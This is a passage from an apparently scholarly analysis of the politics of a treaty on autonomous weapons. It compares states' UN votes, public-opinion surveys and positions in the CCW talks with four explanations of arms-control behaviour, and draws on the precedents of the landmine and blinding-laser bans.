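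More states also support starting negotiations. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members ready to negotiate from the draft text. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) put the figure at 70, a majority of the convention's members, after the September session. The ICRC's *Advocacy paper* for the November conference openly treated the meeting as an opportunity to launch negotiations on a new protocol, a position the ICRC had only been moving towards in 2020.

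There is now something like a core group of states. Brazil, Ireland and Norway led the efforts to start negotiations, according to a Lex International statement carried by The Express Tribune. At the conference, a group of seven (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) pushed for a treaty within a year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Rosert and Sauer had thought that states of the global South needed Western partners, and this group includes both.

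The CCW has hardly changed as a negotiating venue since 2021. After that year's review conference failed, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of states of using consensus to hold the majority "hostage". *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the consensus rule was still in place five years later and that the 2026 conference could agree only to keep talking until 2028. In *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, responded that "we must take the issue elsewhere".

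Supporters now make up well over a third of all states, but that is not enough in a forum that works by consensus. Campaigners put the subject on the agenda and helped build a majority, much as Price would expect. The landmine campaign also had a majority by 1997, and the governments that backed it were willing to negotiate without the others.

### What the public thinks

Campaigners have long cited opinion polls. Ipsos, a polling company, ran three for them between 2017 and 2021. The last covered 20,505 adults in 28 countries. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that 61 per cent opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 21 per cent were in favour. Opponents outnumbered supporters in every country surveyed except India, where 56 per cent were in favour. Of those opposed, 66 per cent said that machines should not be allowed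 to kill and 42 per cent worried about technical failures.

The question may have encouraged such answers, since it opened with a statement that the UN was reviewing the weapons' "strategic, legal and moral implications". The online samples in ten countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia, were also more urban, educated or affluent than the general population.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argued that public opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context. In his experiments, reported in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), more Americans supported the weapons when he described them as militarily necessary. A critic replied in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had invited people to set their moral concerns aside and then measured how many did. The dispute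 matters legally because the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners cite polls as evidence of that conscience.

Later experiments mostly support Horowitz. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for an attack on insurgents during a UN-mandated operation. Most disliked the autonomous drone at first, but support rose sharply when the scenario gave it even a slightly lower risk of hitting the wrong target. Telling people that commanders would be responsible for mistakes had no detectable effect, and there was only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition.

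These results support Rosert and Sauer's warning that better technology could undermine the argument about civilians. They also cast doubt on the remedy, an appeal to dignity, which moved people less than the risk of error did. Ipsos's respondents gave moral reasons first, but the reasons people give may not be the ones that would change their minds.

In *Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues), the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann then ran a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and analysis set in advance, in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what people read about targeting risks and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, reports that people in all four countries reacted similarly to information about risk and that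 the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of the weapons overall. Previous experiments had mostly used American respondents and terrorist targets, so this one makes it less likely that the earlier findings hold only in those cases.

The survey by Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch covered military AI more widely. In January 2026, 9,000 people rated how appropriate six uses were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. A thousand people took part in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Finland, Germany, France, Spain and Italy.

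The autonomous defence system was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89). Describing the system as defensive probably raised its ratings. People were more accepting of software that suggests targets or attack options to humans, and most accepting of non-lethal uses.

Jungherr and colleagues also examined which attitudes were associated with support for the six uses combined. Each extra point on a seven-point measure of belief in AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support (95 per cent interval 0.43 to 0.47). For willingness to use military force, the figure was 0.17. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no association with the combined score (−0.01), although it was clearly associated with lower ratings for the autonomous system.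 A campaign against killer robots may therefore do little to turn people against targeting software.

Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may think their country must not leave a powerful technology to its rivals, though a survey taken at a single moment cannot confirm this. A 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults fits that interpretation. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 39 per cent of respondents supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent opposed it, but support rose to 53 per cent if another country was developing them.

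### Whether opinion moves governments

The countries with the most public opposition to autonomous weapons are not the keenest on a treaty, as they should be if public opposition made governments accept limits. In the 2018 poll, 52 per cent of Americans, 60 per cent of Chinese and 62 per cent of Poles opposed the weapons, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of*. Only 46 per cent of Brazilians did, yet Brazil has been among the leaders of the push for a treaty and the United States among its main opponents. In a poll two years later, opponents of the weapons also outnumbered supporters in Russia and Israel. Of the four governments that Lex International named as key opponents of negotiations, only India's had a public that sided with it in that poll.

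Jungherr and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI lay between countries, and the rest was between people within the same country. Public opinion that differs so little between countries cannot explain much of the variation in what their governments do. Karlas makes the same objection to global campaigns as an explanation.

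Public opinion may still limit what a government can do. Jungherr (2026), in *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*, calls a permissive public an enabling condition for such policies. On that argument, a government facing an indifferent public can choose either course, and only strong, lasting opposition would restrict it. The polls measure what people answer when asked, but few voters choose a party for its position on autonomous weapons. People who dislike a weapon may also not want their own country to give it up while a rival keeps it.

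Organised pressure through parliaments has a better but still mixed record. The Dutch parliament got its government to attend the negotiations on the nuclear weapons ban, but the government then voted against the treaty. Belgium's parliament passed a resolution in 2018 supporting a ban on autonomous weapons, and in 2026 Belgium was one of the seven states asking for a treaty within a year. However, eight years is a long delay, and Belgium, the first country to ban landmines, probably needed less persuading than most.

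## How well the four views explain positions on autonomous weapons

No government has yet had to decide whether to ratify a treaty on autonomous weapons, so tests of the four views have to rely on votes, public statements and conduct in negotiations. Ondřej Rosendorf ran an early statistical test in *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (2021), when some 30 states wanted to ban these weapons before armies adopted them.

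### Who wanted a ban around 2020

Rosendorf started from a government's choice between trying to acquire a new weapon and trying to stop everyone from having it. He argued that governments prefer the second when they lack the capacity to compete or have little incentive to. A state that could never afford swarms of autonomous drones gives up nothing by renouncing them, and a ban might spare it from facing them.

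He tested this on a cross-sectional dataset, which compares states' positions at one moment rather than following each state over time, as a survival analysis does. The more money and technology a state had, the less likely it was to support a ban. States with a strong humanitarian orientation were more likely to support one, as were states closely involved in certain arms control regimes. Democracies and autocracies were both less likely to support a ban than mixed regimes, which have features of each.

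The finding on capacity supports the producer view, particularly the part about expected future advantage. Many of the states with the money and engineers to build autonomous weapons already opposed a ban, though they had not yet built any.

The finding on regimes fits poorly with the advocacy view, since Karlas and Efrat found democracies more willing than other states to accept limits on mines and small arms. Democracies may value autonomous weapons because they keep soldiers out of danger, and autocrats may value them because machines cannot mutiny. Alliances could also explain part of the result, because many rich democracies are US allies.

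The sample limits what these results can show. A rough rule in statistics is to have ten cases of the rarer outcome for every factor in a model, so 30 supporters are enough for about three factors, but Rosendorf reported on at least five. Data from a single point in time also cannot show whether a state changes its position when it becomes richer or starts making drones.

The list of states supporting a ban suggests that region also influences their positions. Stop Killer Robots' *New European poll shows 73% favour banning killer robots* put the number at 30 after Namibia joined in October 2019. Half were in Latin America, and Austria was the only member of the European Union. China was also on the list, but it wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, not their development.

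Rosendorf concluded that it would be "exceedingly difficult" to bring in Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States if campaigners kept insisting on prohibition. The same four had said in November 2018 that they would not support treaty negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots*.

Campaigners have since dropped the demand for a complete ban, and 130 states now call for a treaty. But Russia, Israel and the United States still refuse. The demand for a ban may have kept many other governments away, but it was probably not the main obstacle for these three. South Korea has moved a little, as its votes show.

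The war in Ukraine has also made Rosendorf's data out of date. Armies there now use partly autonomous weapons in combat, so a treaty would no longer be purely preventive.

### Four years of votes in New York

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, first in the First Committee and then, usually in December, in the full Assembly. The totals list yes votes, then no votes, then abstentions. The named states are from the full Assembly's vote, except for 2026, where they are from the First Committee's.

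| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Türkiye, Ukraine; Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria; China, India; Fiji, Nicaragua |
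| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Six states, including Russia and the United States | Seven states |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | – | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Nine states |

The names for 2024 come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The names of the five opponents in 2026 and the number of abstentions come from Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

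Changes in the number of yes votes mostly reflect attendance. In the First Committee, 177 states voted in each of 2023, 2024 and 2026, and 169 voted in 2025. The share voting yes was between 91 and 93 per cent every time. In 2024, the number of yes votes rose by five between the committee and the full Assembly because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added theirs, according to a forum post titled *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

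Support held steady while the resolutions became more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2024 it arranged talks in New York open to every UN member, the first of their kind, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). According to Stop Killer Robots, the Assembly in 2025 asked CCW members to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". The 2026 text called on them to "advance to negotiations".

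The number of yes votes held steady when the text became stronger, which suggests that many governments would vote yes on almost any wording. If the resolutions had required governments to give anything up, the stronger text should have lost some votes. The word "instrument" also makes it easier to vote yes, because it could mean a binding or a non-binding agreement. Still, most governments may want negotiations.

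The few states that voted no or abstained are therefore the most informative, and most of them fit the producer or security view. Russia voted against even the mild 2023 text, and against four of the text's passages in separate votes, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. India, which had voted no, abstained in 2024. Nicaragua also abstained that year, although it had been one of the 30 states calling for a ban. None of the four views would have predicted Nicaragua's abstention.

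Russia's partners have not consistently sided with it. Belarus has voted with Russia in every year for which voters are named above. Mali, where Russian forces were fighting alongside the government, did so in 2023 but not in 2024. Kazakhstan, which is in a military alliance with Russia, co-sponsored the 2025 resolution, as did Cuba and Venezuela.

### Support in Geneva

Statements about negotiations are a stricter test than votes at the UN in New York. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), 35 of the 58 replies to the Secretary-General's 2024 request for views clearly supported negotiating a binding instrument, and 47 supported some kind of prohibition or regulation. Only 12 mentioned a need to prohibit weapons that target people.

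The best measure since then is support for the text drafted by the CCW's expert group under a Dutch chair. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research counted 46 supporters by the end of 2025, another 26 after the March 2026 session and four more that September. Of these 76 countries, 70 belong to the CCW.

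The jump in March 2026 is weaker evidence of support than its size suggests. It included a statement by the African Group, which speaks for all the African members of the CCW, so some governments were counted without making a statement of their own, though any that disagreed with the group could have said so. Some of the 76 have also never said that they want the result to be legally binding.

Midway through the Review Conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This is not an increase on the 76, because that figure counted support for a particular draft and the 98 counts support for binding law in general. By September, Automated Decision Research had recorded 130 states in favour of binding law, counting statements made at any time since its monitoring began.

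Opponents of a binding instrument are overrepresented among the countries that speak most in the talks. Automated Decision Research found that 26 countries made at least five contributions each to the March 2026 session. Eight of them, or 31 per cent, did not support a binding instrument, although only about a dozen states worldwide openly oppose one. Russia spoke most often. At the final session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more by the last morning.

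The advocacy view explains well which states joined the majority. The majority grew in regional blocs, first in Latin America and then in Africa, as one would expect if governments follow their neighbours. But most of these countries also have no autonomous weapons to give up, so the producer view predicts mostly the same countries.

### When the United States changed its vote

The United States has never wanted a treaty. In 2021 it was one of the states arguing that existing law was sufficient, along with India and Russia, according to Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (2021). But it supported milder statements. In October 2022 it was one of 70 countries that favoured limits in a joint statement at the First Committee, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*. It voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024,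 but against the 2025 resolution, under the Trump administration.

This is close to a natural experiment on the alliance view. Between the two votes, the country that protects the allies reversed its position, while no ally's geography, industry or system of government changed much. If allies follow their protector, many should have switched to voting no, or at least to abstaining.

None of the United States' 36 treaty allies had switched to voting no by 2026, when four other states voted no alongside it. These allies are the 31 other members of NATO, plus Australia, Japan, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand. Only nine states abstained, so at least 27 of the 36 allies either voted yes or missed the vote. Few can have missed it, because only 16 UN members did.

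Some allies went further in the opposite direction. Belgium and the Philippines co-sponsored the 2025 resolution that the United States voted against. In October 2026 Belgium was among the seven states that proposed treaty negotiations, and Norway called for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", as Løvold reported.

The allies that had worked most closely with Washington are a harder test. In 2023 Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea joined the United States in submitting draft articles to the expert group. The articles restated limits that the seven governments believed the laws of war already imposed. The six allies agreed with the American position on a treaty and had the most reason to follow a change in it, but none of them voted no in 2026.

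Israel is the only close US partner that moved the same way. It abstained in 2023 and 2024 and voted no in 2026. But it had been less supportive than the United States in those earlier votes and had refused treaty talks since at least 2018. It may have wanted to vote no all along and found this easier once the United States did too.

Even before the United States changed its vote, some allies were not following it. In 2024 it voted yes, while six NATO members (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Türkiye) abstained.

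A change of policy explains the shift in the American vote better than the resolution's wording does. The resolution changed along with the vote, which weakens the test, but the 2025 text should have been easier for a sceptical government to accept because it did not arrange another round of talks in New York. Stop Killer Robots called the text a modest approach.

The alliance view holds only in the narrower form that the nuclear weapons ban suggested, since American protection does not yet depend on autonomous weapons. Allies that vote yes in New York can still let the United States block a treaty in Geneva, and some probably prefer this arrangement.

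### Whether Russia's neighbours abstained

If the security view is right, states that fear Russia should avoid commitments that might deprive them of a useful weapon. Of the 14 countries that share a land border with Russia, eight have clear reason to fear it: Estonia, Finland, Georgia, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway, Poland and Ukraine. In the December 2024 vote, five of these eight (63 per cent) abstained, compared with about 6 per cent of all other states that voted.

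The abstainers overlap closely with the states that later left the mine ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland did both. Finland left the mine ban but had not abstained, and Norway did neither. Romania, which borders Ukraine but not Russia, abstained but has stayed in the mine ban.

The timing fits the threat view less well. None of the eight states abstained or voted no in December 2023, when the full-scale war in Ukraine was already 22 months old. A year later the threat had not changed much, but the new resolution created talks in New York, outside the consensus rule of the CCW. Abstentions in the full Assembly then fell from 15 to 7 in 2025, when the resolution no longer arranged such talks.

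These governments may have worried about the choice of forum because of the threat from Russia. Russia can block a treaty in Geneva, but any treaty agreed there would have to include Russia. A process in New York might produce a treaty that bound Poland and Estonia while Russia stayed out, as happened with landmines. If that was their reasoning, the security view is right about their motive, and its only error is the prediction that threatened states will oppose every resolution on the subject.

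Moldova is a clear exception to the security view. Russian troops have been stationed in its breakaway region of Transnistria since the early 1990s, yet Moldova co-sponsored the 2025 resolution. It has little money for autonomous weapons, so Rosendorf's finding on capacity would better explain its support.

### Britain, France, Germany and China

Press reports disagree about whether these four governments would accept binding rules, partly because the phrase "binding rules" is ambiguous. The laws of war already bind every army, so a government can truthfully say that it supports binding rules on autonomous weapons while opposing any new ones. The governments' own statements are clearer than the press reports.

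Britain sets limits for itself but does not want a treaty. In its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence said it would be unacceptable for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In Geneva, British diplomats have argued that existing law is enough if states agree on how to apply it.

France and Germany are more open to new rules. In 2022 they and five other European states submitted a working paper proposing that states outlaw autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* likewise lists Germany and the Netherlands among the states that want to ban some uses and regulate others. France and Germany could therefore sign a treaty that did both. But few armies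 want a weapon that is completely outside human control, so the two countries would give up little by accepting the ban they proposed.

China says it supports a ban, but defines the banned weapon so narrowly that hardly any weapon would qualify. In a 2022 working paper, it described an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human intervention through the whole process, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The Harpy would fall outside this definition because it attacks only radars. China could join a treaty with that definition and keep everything it is known to be building.

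China's position also differs from those of the other two large military powers, Russia and the United States, which reject a treaty altogether. Bode et al. (2023) studied how the three countries develop autonomous weapons technologies and argue about them in the CCW. They concluded that the countries' differences make agreement harder, especially in a forum that works by consensus.

### What each view predicts for ten states

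The table below compares each state's position on a treaty with what the four views predict under some simple rules. The security view predicts that states with a dangerous rival will refuse. The alliance view predicts that states that depend on the United States will refuse, and makes no prediction for the others. The producer view predicts that states will refuse if they make or use weapons close to full autonomy, or have a large stake in armed drones. The advocacy view predicts that democracies will accept. Other people might fill in some of the cells differently.

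| State | Security | Alliance | Producer | Advocacy | What the state has done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Accept | – | Accept | Accept | Leads the push for a treaty |
| Brazil | Accept | – | Accept | Accept | Leads the push for a treaty |
| Pakistan | Refuse | – | Refuse | Refuse | Calls for a treaty |
| China | Refuse | – | Refuse | Refuse | Supports a very narrow ban |
| India | Refuse | – | Refuse | Accept | Opposes negotiations |
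| Türkiye | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Unclear | Abstained in 2023 and 2024 |
| Ukraine | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Abstained in 2024 |
| South Korea | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Refused treaty talks in 2018, later voted yes in New York |
| Britain | Unclear | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Says existing law is enough |
| Israel | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Opposes negotiations |

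**Austria** has no hostile neighbours, belongs to no military alliance and isn't reported to make autonomous weapons. It has sponsored the UN resolutions since 2023. Its position fits every view that makes a prediction about it, so the case is little help in deciding which view is best.

**Brazil** is slightly more informative because it has a substantial arms industry. It proposed a binding instrument with Austria and Chile in 2018 and delivered the joint statements of 2025 and 2026 on the expert group's text. However, its industry earns little from autonomous weapons, and a government can more easily give up a product its companies might make one day than one they already sell. Brazil is also in a region where war between states is rare and most governments support a treaty.

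**Pakistan** is the largest surprise. It has a nuclear-armed rival, makes armed drones and refuses to join the bans on mines and cluster munitions. Yet in 2013 it became the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, and it was one of the five most active countries at the March 2026 session. The most likely reason is that Pakistan expects India to win an arms race. In Glaser's terms, Indian autonomous weapons may harm Pakistan (*h*) more than its own would benefit it (*v*). But on this reasoning, joining a ban makes sense only if it makes India more likely to give up the weapons. Pakistan also risks little by asking for a treaty while India opposes one. Its record on mines suggests that it would hesitate to join without India.

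**China** abstained in 2023 and 2024, although the security view predicts a no vote because China fears American weapons, and the producer view predicts one because it has a large industry of its own. The cover of Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) shows a Chinese ground robot beside American, Israeli and South Korean systems. Supporting a ban that changes nothing lets China avoid the criticism that Russia and the United States attract, without weakening its military.

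**India** fits the security and producer views. It has two rivals with nuclear weapons, owns Harpy drones and has a state-owned arms industry. The advocacy view fails as a claim about democracies but does better as a claim about public opinion, since India was the only country in the Ipsos poll where most people supported autonomous weapons.

**Türkiye** is the case that the producer view explains best. It belongs to NATO, but it abstained in both years when the United States voted yes. It joined the mine ban together with Greece, so it does not reject humanitarian arms treaties on principle. Drones have become one of its most successful exports, and it makes the Kargu-2.

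**Ukraine** has more reason than any other state to keep every weapon it can make, especially drones that still work under jamming. It has also suffered from such weapons, and Løvold mentions reports that autonomous weapons have killed civilians there. Ukraine abstained in 2024 but did not vote no in any of the three years for which the names are known. This is a mild position for a country at war, though voting no would have put it on the same side as Russia.

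**South Korea** faces North Korea, hosts American troops and makes sentry guns that can find people on their own. Three of the four views therefore predict that it would refuse limits, and in 2018 it did refuse treaty negotiations. But in New York it voted yes in 2023 and 2024, and it did not join the United States in voting no in 2026. It was very active in the final session of the expert group, which suggests that it wants to shape the rules. That would be sensible for a state that may have to live with them, but it is not evidence that South Korea would join a strict treaty.

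**Britain** is the clearest case in Europe that the advocacy view fails to explain. It is a democracy that joined both the mine and cluster munition bans, its campaign groups have access to parliament, and most of its neighbours accept new rules. According to Løvold, 94 per cent of British respondents in an October 2026 poll for the Future of Life Institute supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. The government still prefers to rely on existing law. In 2021, Stop Killer Robots named Britain as one of the five countries most active in developing such weapons, with China, Israel, Russia and the United States.

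**Israel** has dangerous enemies, close ties to the United States and the world's best-known autonomous weapon. Three of the four views therefore predict that it will refuse limits, and we can't tell from its position which of them is right.

### The advocacy view misses most often

China and Ukraine have taken positions too mixed to score. If Türkiye's abstentions and South Korea's 2018 position count as refusals, the producer view is right about all of the other eight states except Pakistan. The security view makes clear predictions about seven states and is also wrong only about Pakistan. The alliance view is right about all four states it covers, but the producer view also predicts that those four will refuse, so they aren't independent evidence for the alliance view. Belgium and Norway, allies without a large stake in these weapons, both support treaty negotiations.

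The advocacy view makes seven clear predictions, and only two are right, those for Austria and Brazil. It predicts that India, South Korea, Britain and Israel will accept limits because they are democracies, but all four refuse. It also predicts that Pakistan will refuse limits, but Pakistan accepts them. Rosendorf found a similar pattern among democracies in data covering many more states, where they were less likely than mixed regimes to support a ban.

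This count puts the advocacy view at a disadvantage, because eight of the ten states make or use weapons close to full autonomy or have a large stake in armed drones, and most have serious enemies. A random sample of UN members would include many more countries like Austria or Namibia, and the advocacy view would match more of the positions. It would still be hard to show that advocacy was the reason, since such countries also have little to lose by accepting limits.

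The alliance view predicts votes less well than treaty positions. It implied that after 2025 dozens of allies would follow the United States in voting no, but none of the 36 allies did. The producer view also gets some votes wrong, such as the yes votes of Britain and South Korea, but its errors are easier to explain because a vote doesn't require any state to give up a weapon. In November 2026, the broadcaster CNA reported that opposition from big arms producers had left open whether future measures would be binding. The governments opposed were ones that the producer view would predict.

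## Whether findings about landmines carry over to military AI

Most research on who joins weapons treaties concerns mines, cluster munitions and older weapons, because states have had years or decades to join or refuse those treaties. Using it to forecast positions on autonomous weapons relies on an analogy, which goes roughly like this:

1. The governments that would decide on a treaty are the ones that decided on mines, and they have mostly the same rivals, allies and parliaments.
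2. Giving up autonomous weapons would cost them about as much as giving up mines did.
3. Victims, campaigners and other governments would put similar pressure on them to join.
4. They could tell about equally well what the treaty forbids and whether a rival obeys it.
5. So threats, alliances, production, democracy and regional example should predict who joins about as well as they did for mines.

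The safest claim is that the governments are the same, but a state can judge the same weapon differently once its neighbour becomes more dangerous. Finland, for example, joined the mine ban in 2012 and left it in 2026.

The claims about cost, pressure and compliance correspond to terms in the security view's rough formula, in which a state benefits from joining if *b* + *p* × *h* is greater than *v*. Cost depends mainly on *v*, the weapon's value to the state's own defence. Victims and campaigns affect *b*, which includes fewer casualties and goodwill abroad. Clear rules and good verification raise *p*, the effect of joining on the chance that a rival gives up the weapon. A higher *p* gives more weight to *h*, the harm from the rival's weapon. If these terms differ between mines and autonomous weapons, the same governments may choose differently.

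### Which limits have lasted

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, surveyed more than 40 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the cluster munition ban. They wanted to know why some limits restrained armies and others collapsed. In their account, a limit has to be both desirable, meaning that governments find the weapon more horrible than useful, and feasible. A feasible limit has a clear rule that armies can follow in combat, and rivals can see whether they do. It helps if only a few states need to agree.

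A weapon's military value matters most to whether states accept limits on it. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but European armies had widely adopted them by the end of the 12th century. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical ones, but nuclear-armed states keep theirs because nothing else gives the same advantage. States have still limited some useful weapons. Expanding bullets stop a person more reliably than ordinary ones, and police forces use them, but armies have mostly kept to an 1899 ban.

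Complete bans lasted better than rules that allowed a weapon only in some circumstances. Agreements of 1930 and 1936 required a submarine to warn a merchant ship and provide for its crew's safety before sinking it. But a merchant ship could ram or shell a submarine that surfaced to give the warning. Germany ordered its submarines to follow the rules when the Second World War began and relaxed them within weeks. The US Navy ordered unrestricted attacks within hours of Pearl Harbor.

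Judging by the submarine rules, states may well break the conditions on use in the two-tier treaty that campaigners now want. A rule that a person must approve each attack is hardest to follow when jamming cuts the link to the weapon, which is also when autonomy is most useful.

Rules on use attract more of the major powers than bans do. Campaigners have cited the mine ban as a model, but *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) draws a different lesson from the 1996 CCW protocol, which restricts mines without banning them. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all joined that protocol but reject the mine ban. However, Scharre and Lamberth count the CCW's original mine rules of 1980 as a failure, because many armies ignored the requirement to mark minefields. Major powers may find it easiest to join the limits that restrain them least.

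This survey explains which limits hold, not which states join them. It also covers only weapons that somebody tried to limit, and its ratings are judgements. Scharre and Lamberth admit that they cannot easily say why a laser that blinds a soldier should count as worse than a weapon that kills, so people may call a weapon "horrible" partly because governments have agreed to ban it. Still, later events support their reasoning about mines. In 2022 they rated the mine ban as generally successful but noted that Russia's neighbours might come to regret giving up a useful weapon, and five of those neighbours have since left the ban.

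### Four weapons compared

| | Mines | Cluster munitions | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value at the time of negotiation | Falling for most armies | Moderate, but many stocks were old | Low | Rising |
| Visible victims | Many civilians, long after wars end | Many civilians, long after wars end | None yet | Some, with the same wounds as from other weapons |
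| Substitutes | Anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off | Shells with a few guided submunitions | Lasers that dazzle temporarily | Remotely piloted weapons, unless jamming cuts the link |
| Definition | Fairly easy | Possible, with long exceptions | Easy, because the ban is narrow | Disputed, because autonomy comes in degrees |
| Verification | Reports on stockpiles, no inspections | Reports on stockpiles, no inspections | No inspections | Very hard, because the difference may lie only in software |
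| Civilian uses | None | None | Many for lasers, none for blinding | Many for the drones, cameras and software |

Autonomous weapons differ most from mines in military value. A remotely piloted drone can replace an autonomous one for many tasks, but Sauer notes that even an unjammed radio link causes a delay and may reveal the drone's position. Remote control is therefore a poorer substitute for autonomy than anti-vehicle mines were for the anti-personnel mines that most European armies gave up.

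Mines and cluster munitions also left evidence that campaigners could count. Scharre and Lamberth cite a figure of more than 110 million mines in 68 countries by the mid-1990s. During the Kosovo war, American and British aircraft reportedly dropped 2,000 cluster bombs containing 380,000 submunitions. If 5 per cent failed to explode, about 19,000 remained on the ground. An autonomous weapon usually leaves no such danger behind, and investigators may be unable to tell whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

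The difference between landmines and military AI is smaller than it looks when it comes to definitions. The mine and cluster munition bans state a simple prohibition and put the complicated exceptions in the definitions. Negotiators could do this because the weapons already existed and they knew which ones they wanted to keep. Scharre and Lamberth recommend basing rules for weapons that are still changing on the weapon's purpose, since technical details go out of date. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans gas in about 350 words, and governments have applied it to chemicals invented long afterwards. The Chemical Weapons Convention runs to more than 200 pages, but its members still had to amend it to cover novichok nerve agents.

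Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* likewise concludes that lessons from earlier treaties apply to new technology but need adapting, with more attention to use and intent. But compliance with a rule about intent is even harder to verify than compliance with one about hardware.

Civilian uses of a technology make a treaty harder to agree, but not impossible. Ford (2021), in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, recounts how the League of Nations' disarmament talks of 1926–27 stalled over aircraft. Delegates could not agree whether to limit civil aviation, since an air force could convert civilian planes. They also disagreed about whether to measure air power by engine horsepower, payload or personnel, and each government tended to favour the measure that suited it. Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on all military AI to a ban on using industrial technology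 in war, which nobody could have kept. But states did ban poison gas without banning chemistry, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would likewise have to limit a particular use.

### The blinding laser protocol of 1995

The CCW's fourth protocol is the nearest precedent for banning a weapon before armies widely use it. It prohibits using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are parties to it, and all except China have voted against at least one UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

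Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, but for almost a decade states rejected such proposals as science fiction, according to an ICRC blog post (2019). In 1994 the ICRC published a pamphlet that compared lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. In early 1995, two laser weapons that could blind people went on sale. The US Defense Department cancelled its research programme and supported negotiations, and states adopted the protocol that October.

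According to the post, a weapon's arrival on the battlefield can prompt regulation, and the laser case supports this up to a point. By 1995 blinding lasers were developed enough for ministries to take seriously, but no army depended on them. The ban also required armies to give up little, since they could keep their other lasers, even those that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Threats, alliances and production kept almost no states from joining, presumably because so little was at stake.

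In November 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented the protocol on blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof agreed that new rules were needed but replied that the comparison ignored crucial differences. Sauer, who supported a ban, also thought the precedent was of limited use, because autonomy has more military value and many more civilian uses than blinding lasers.

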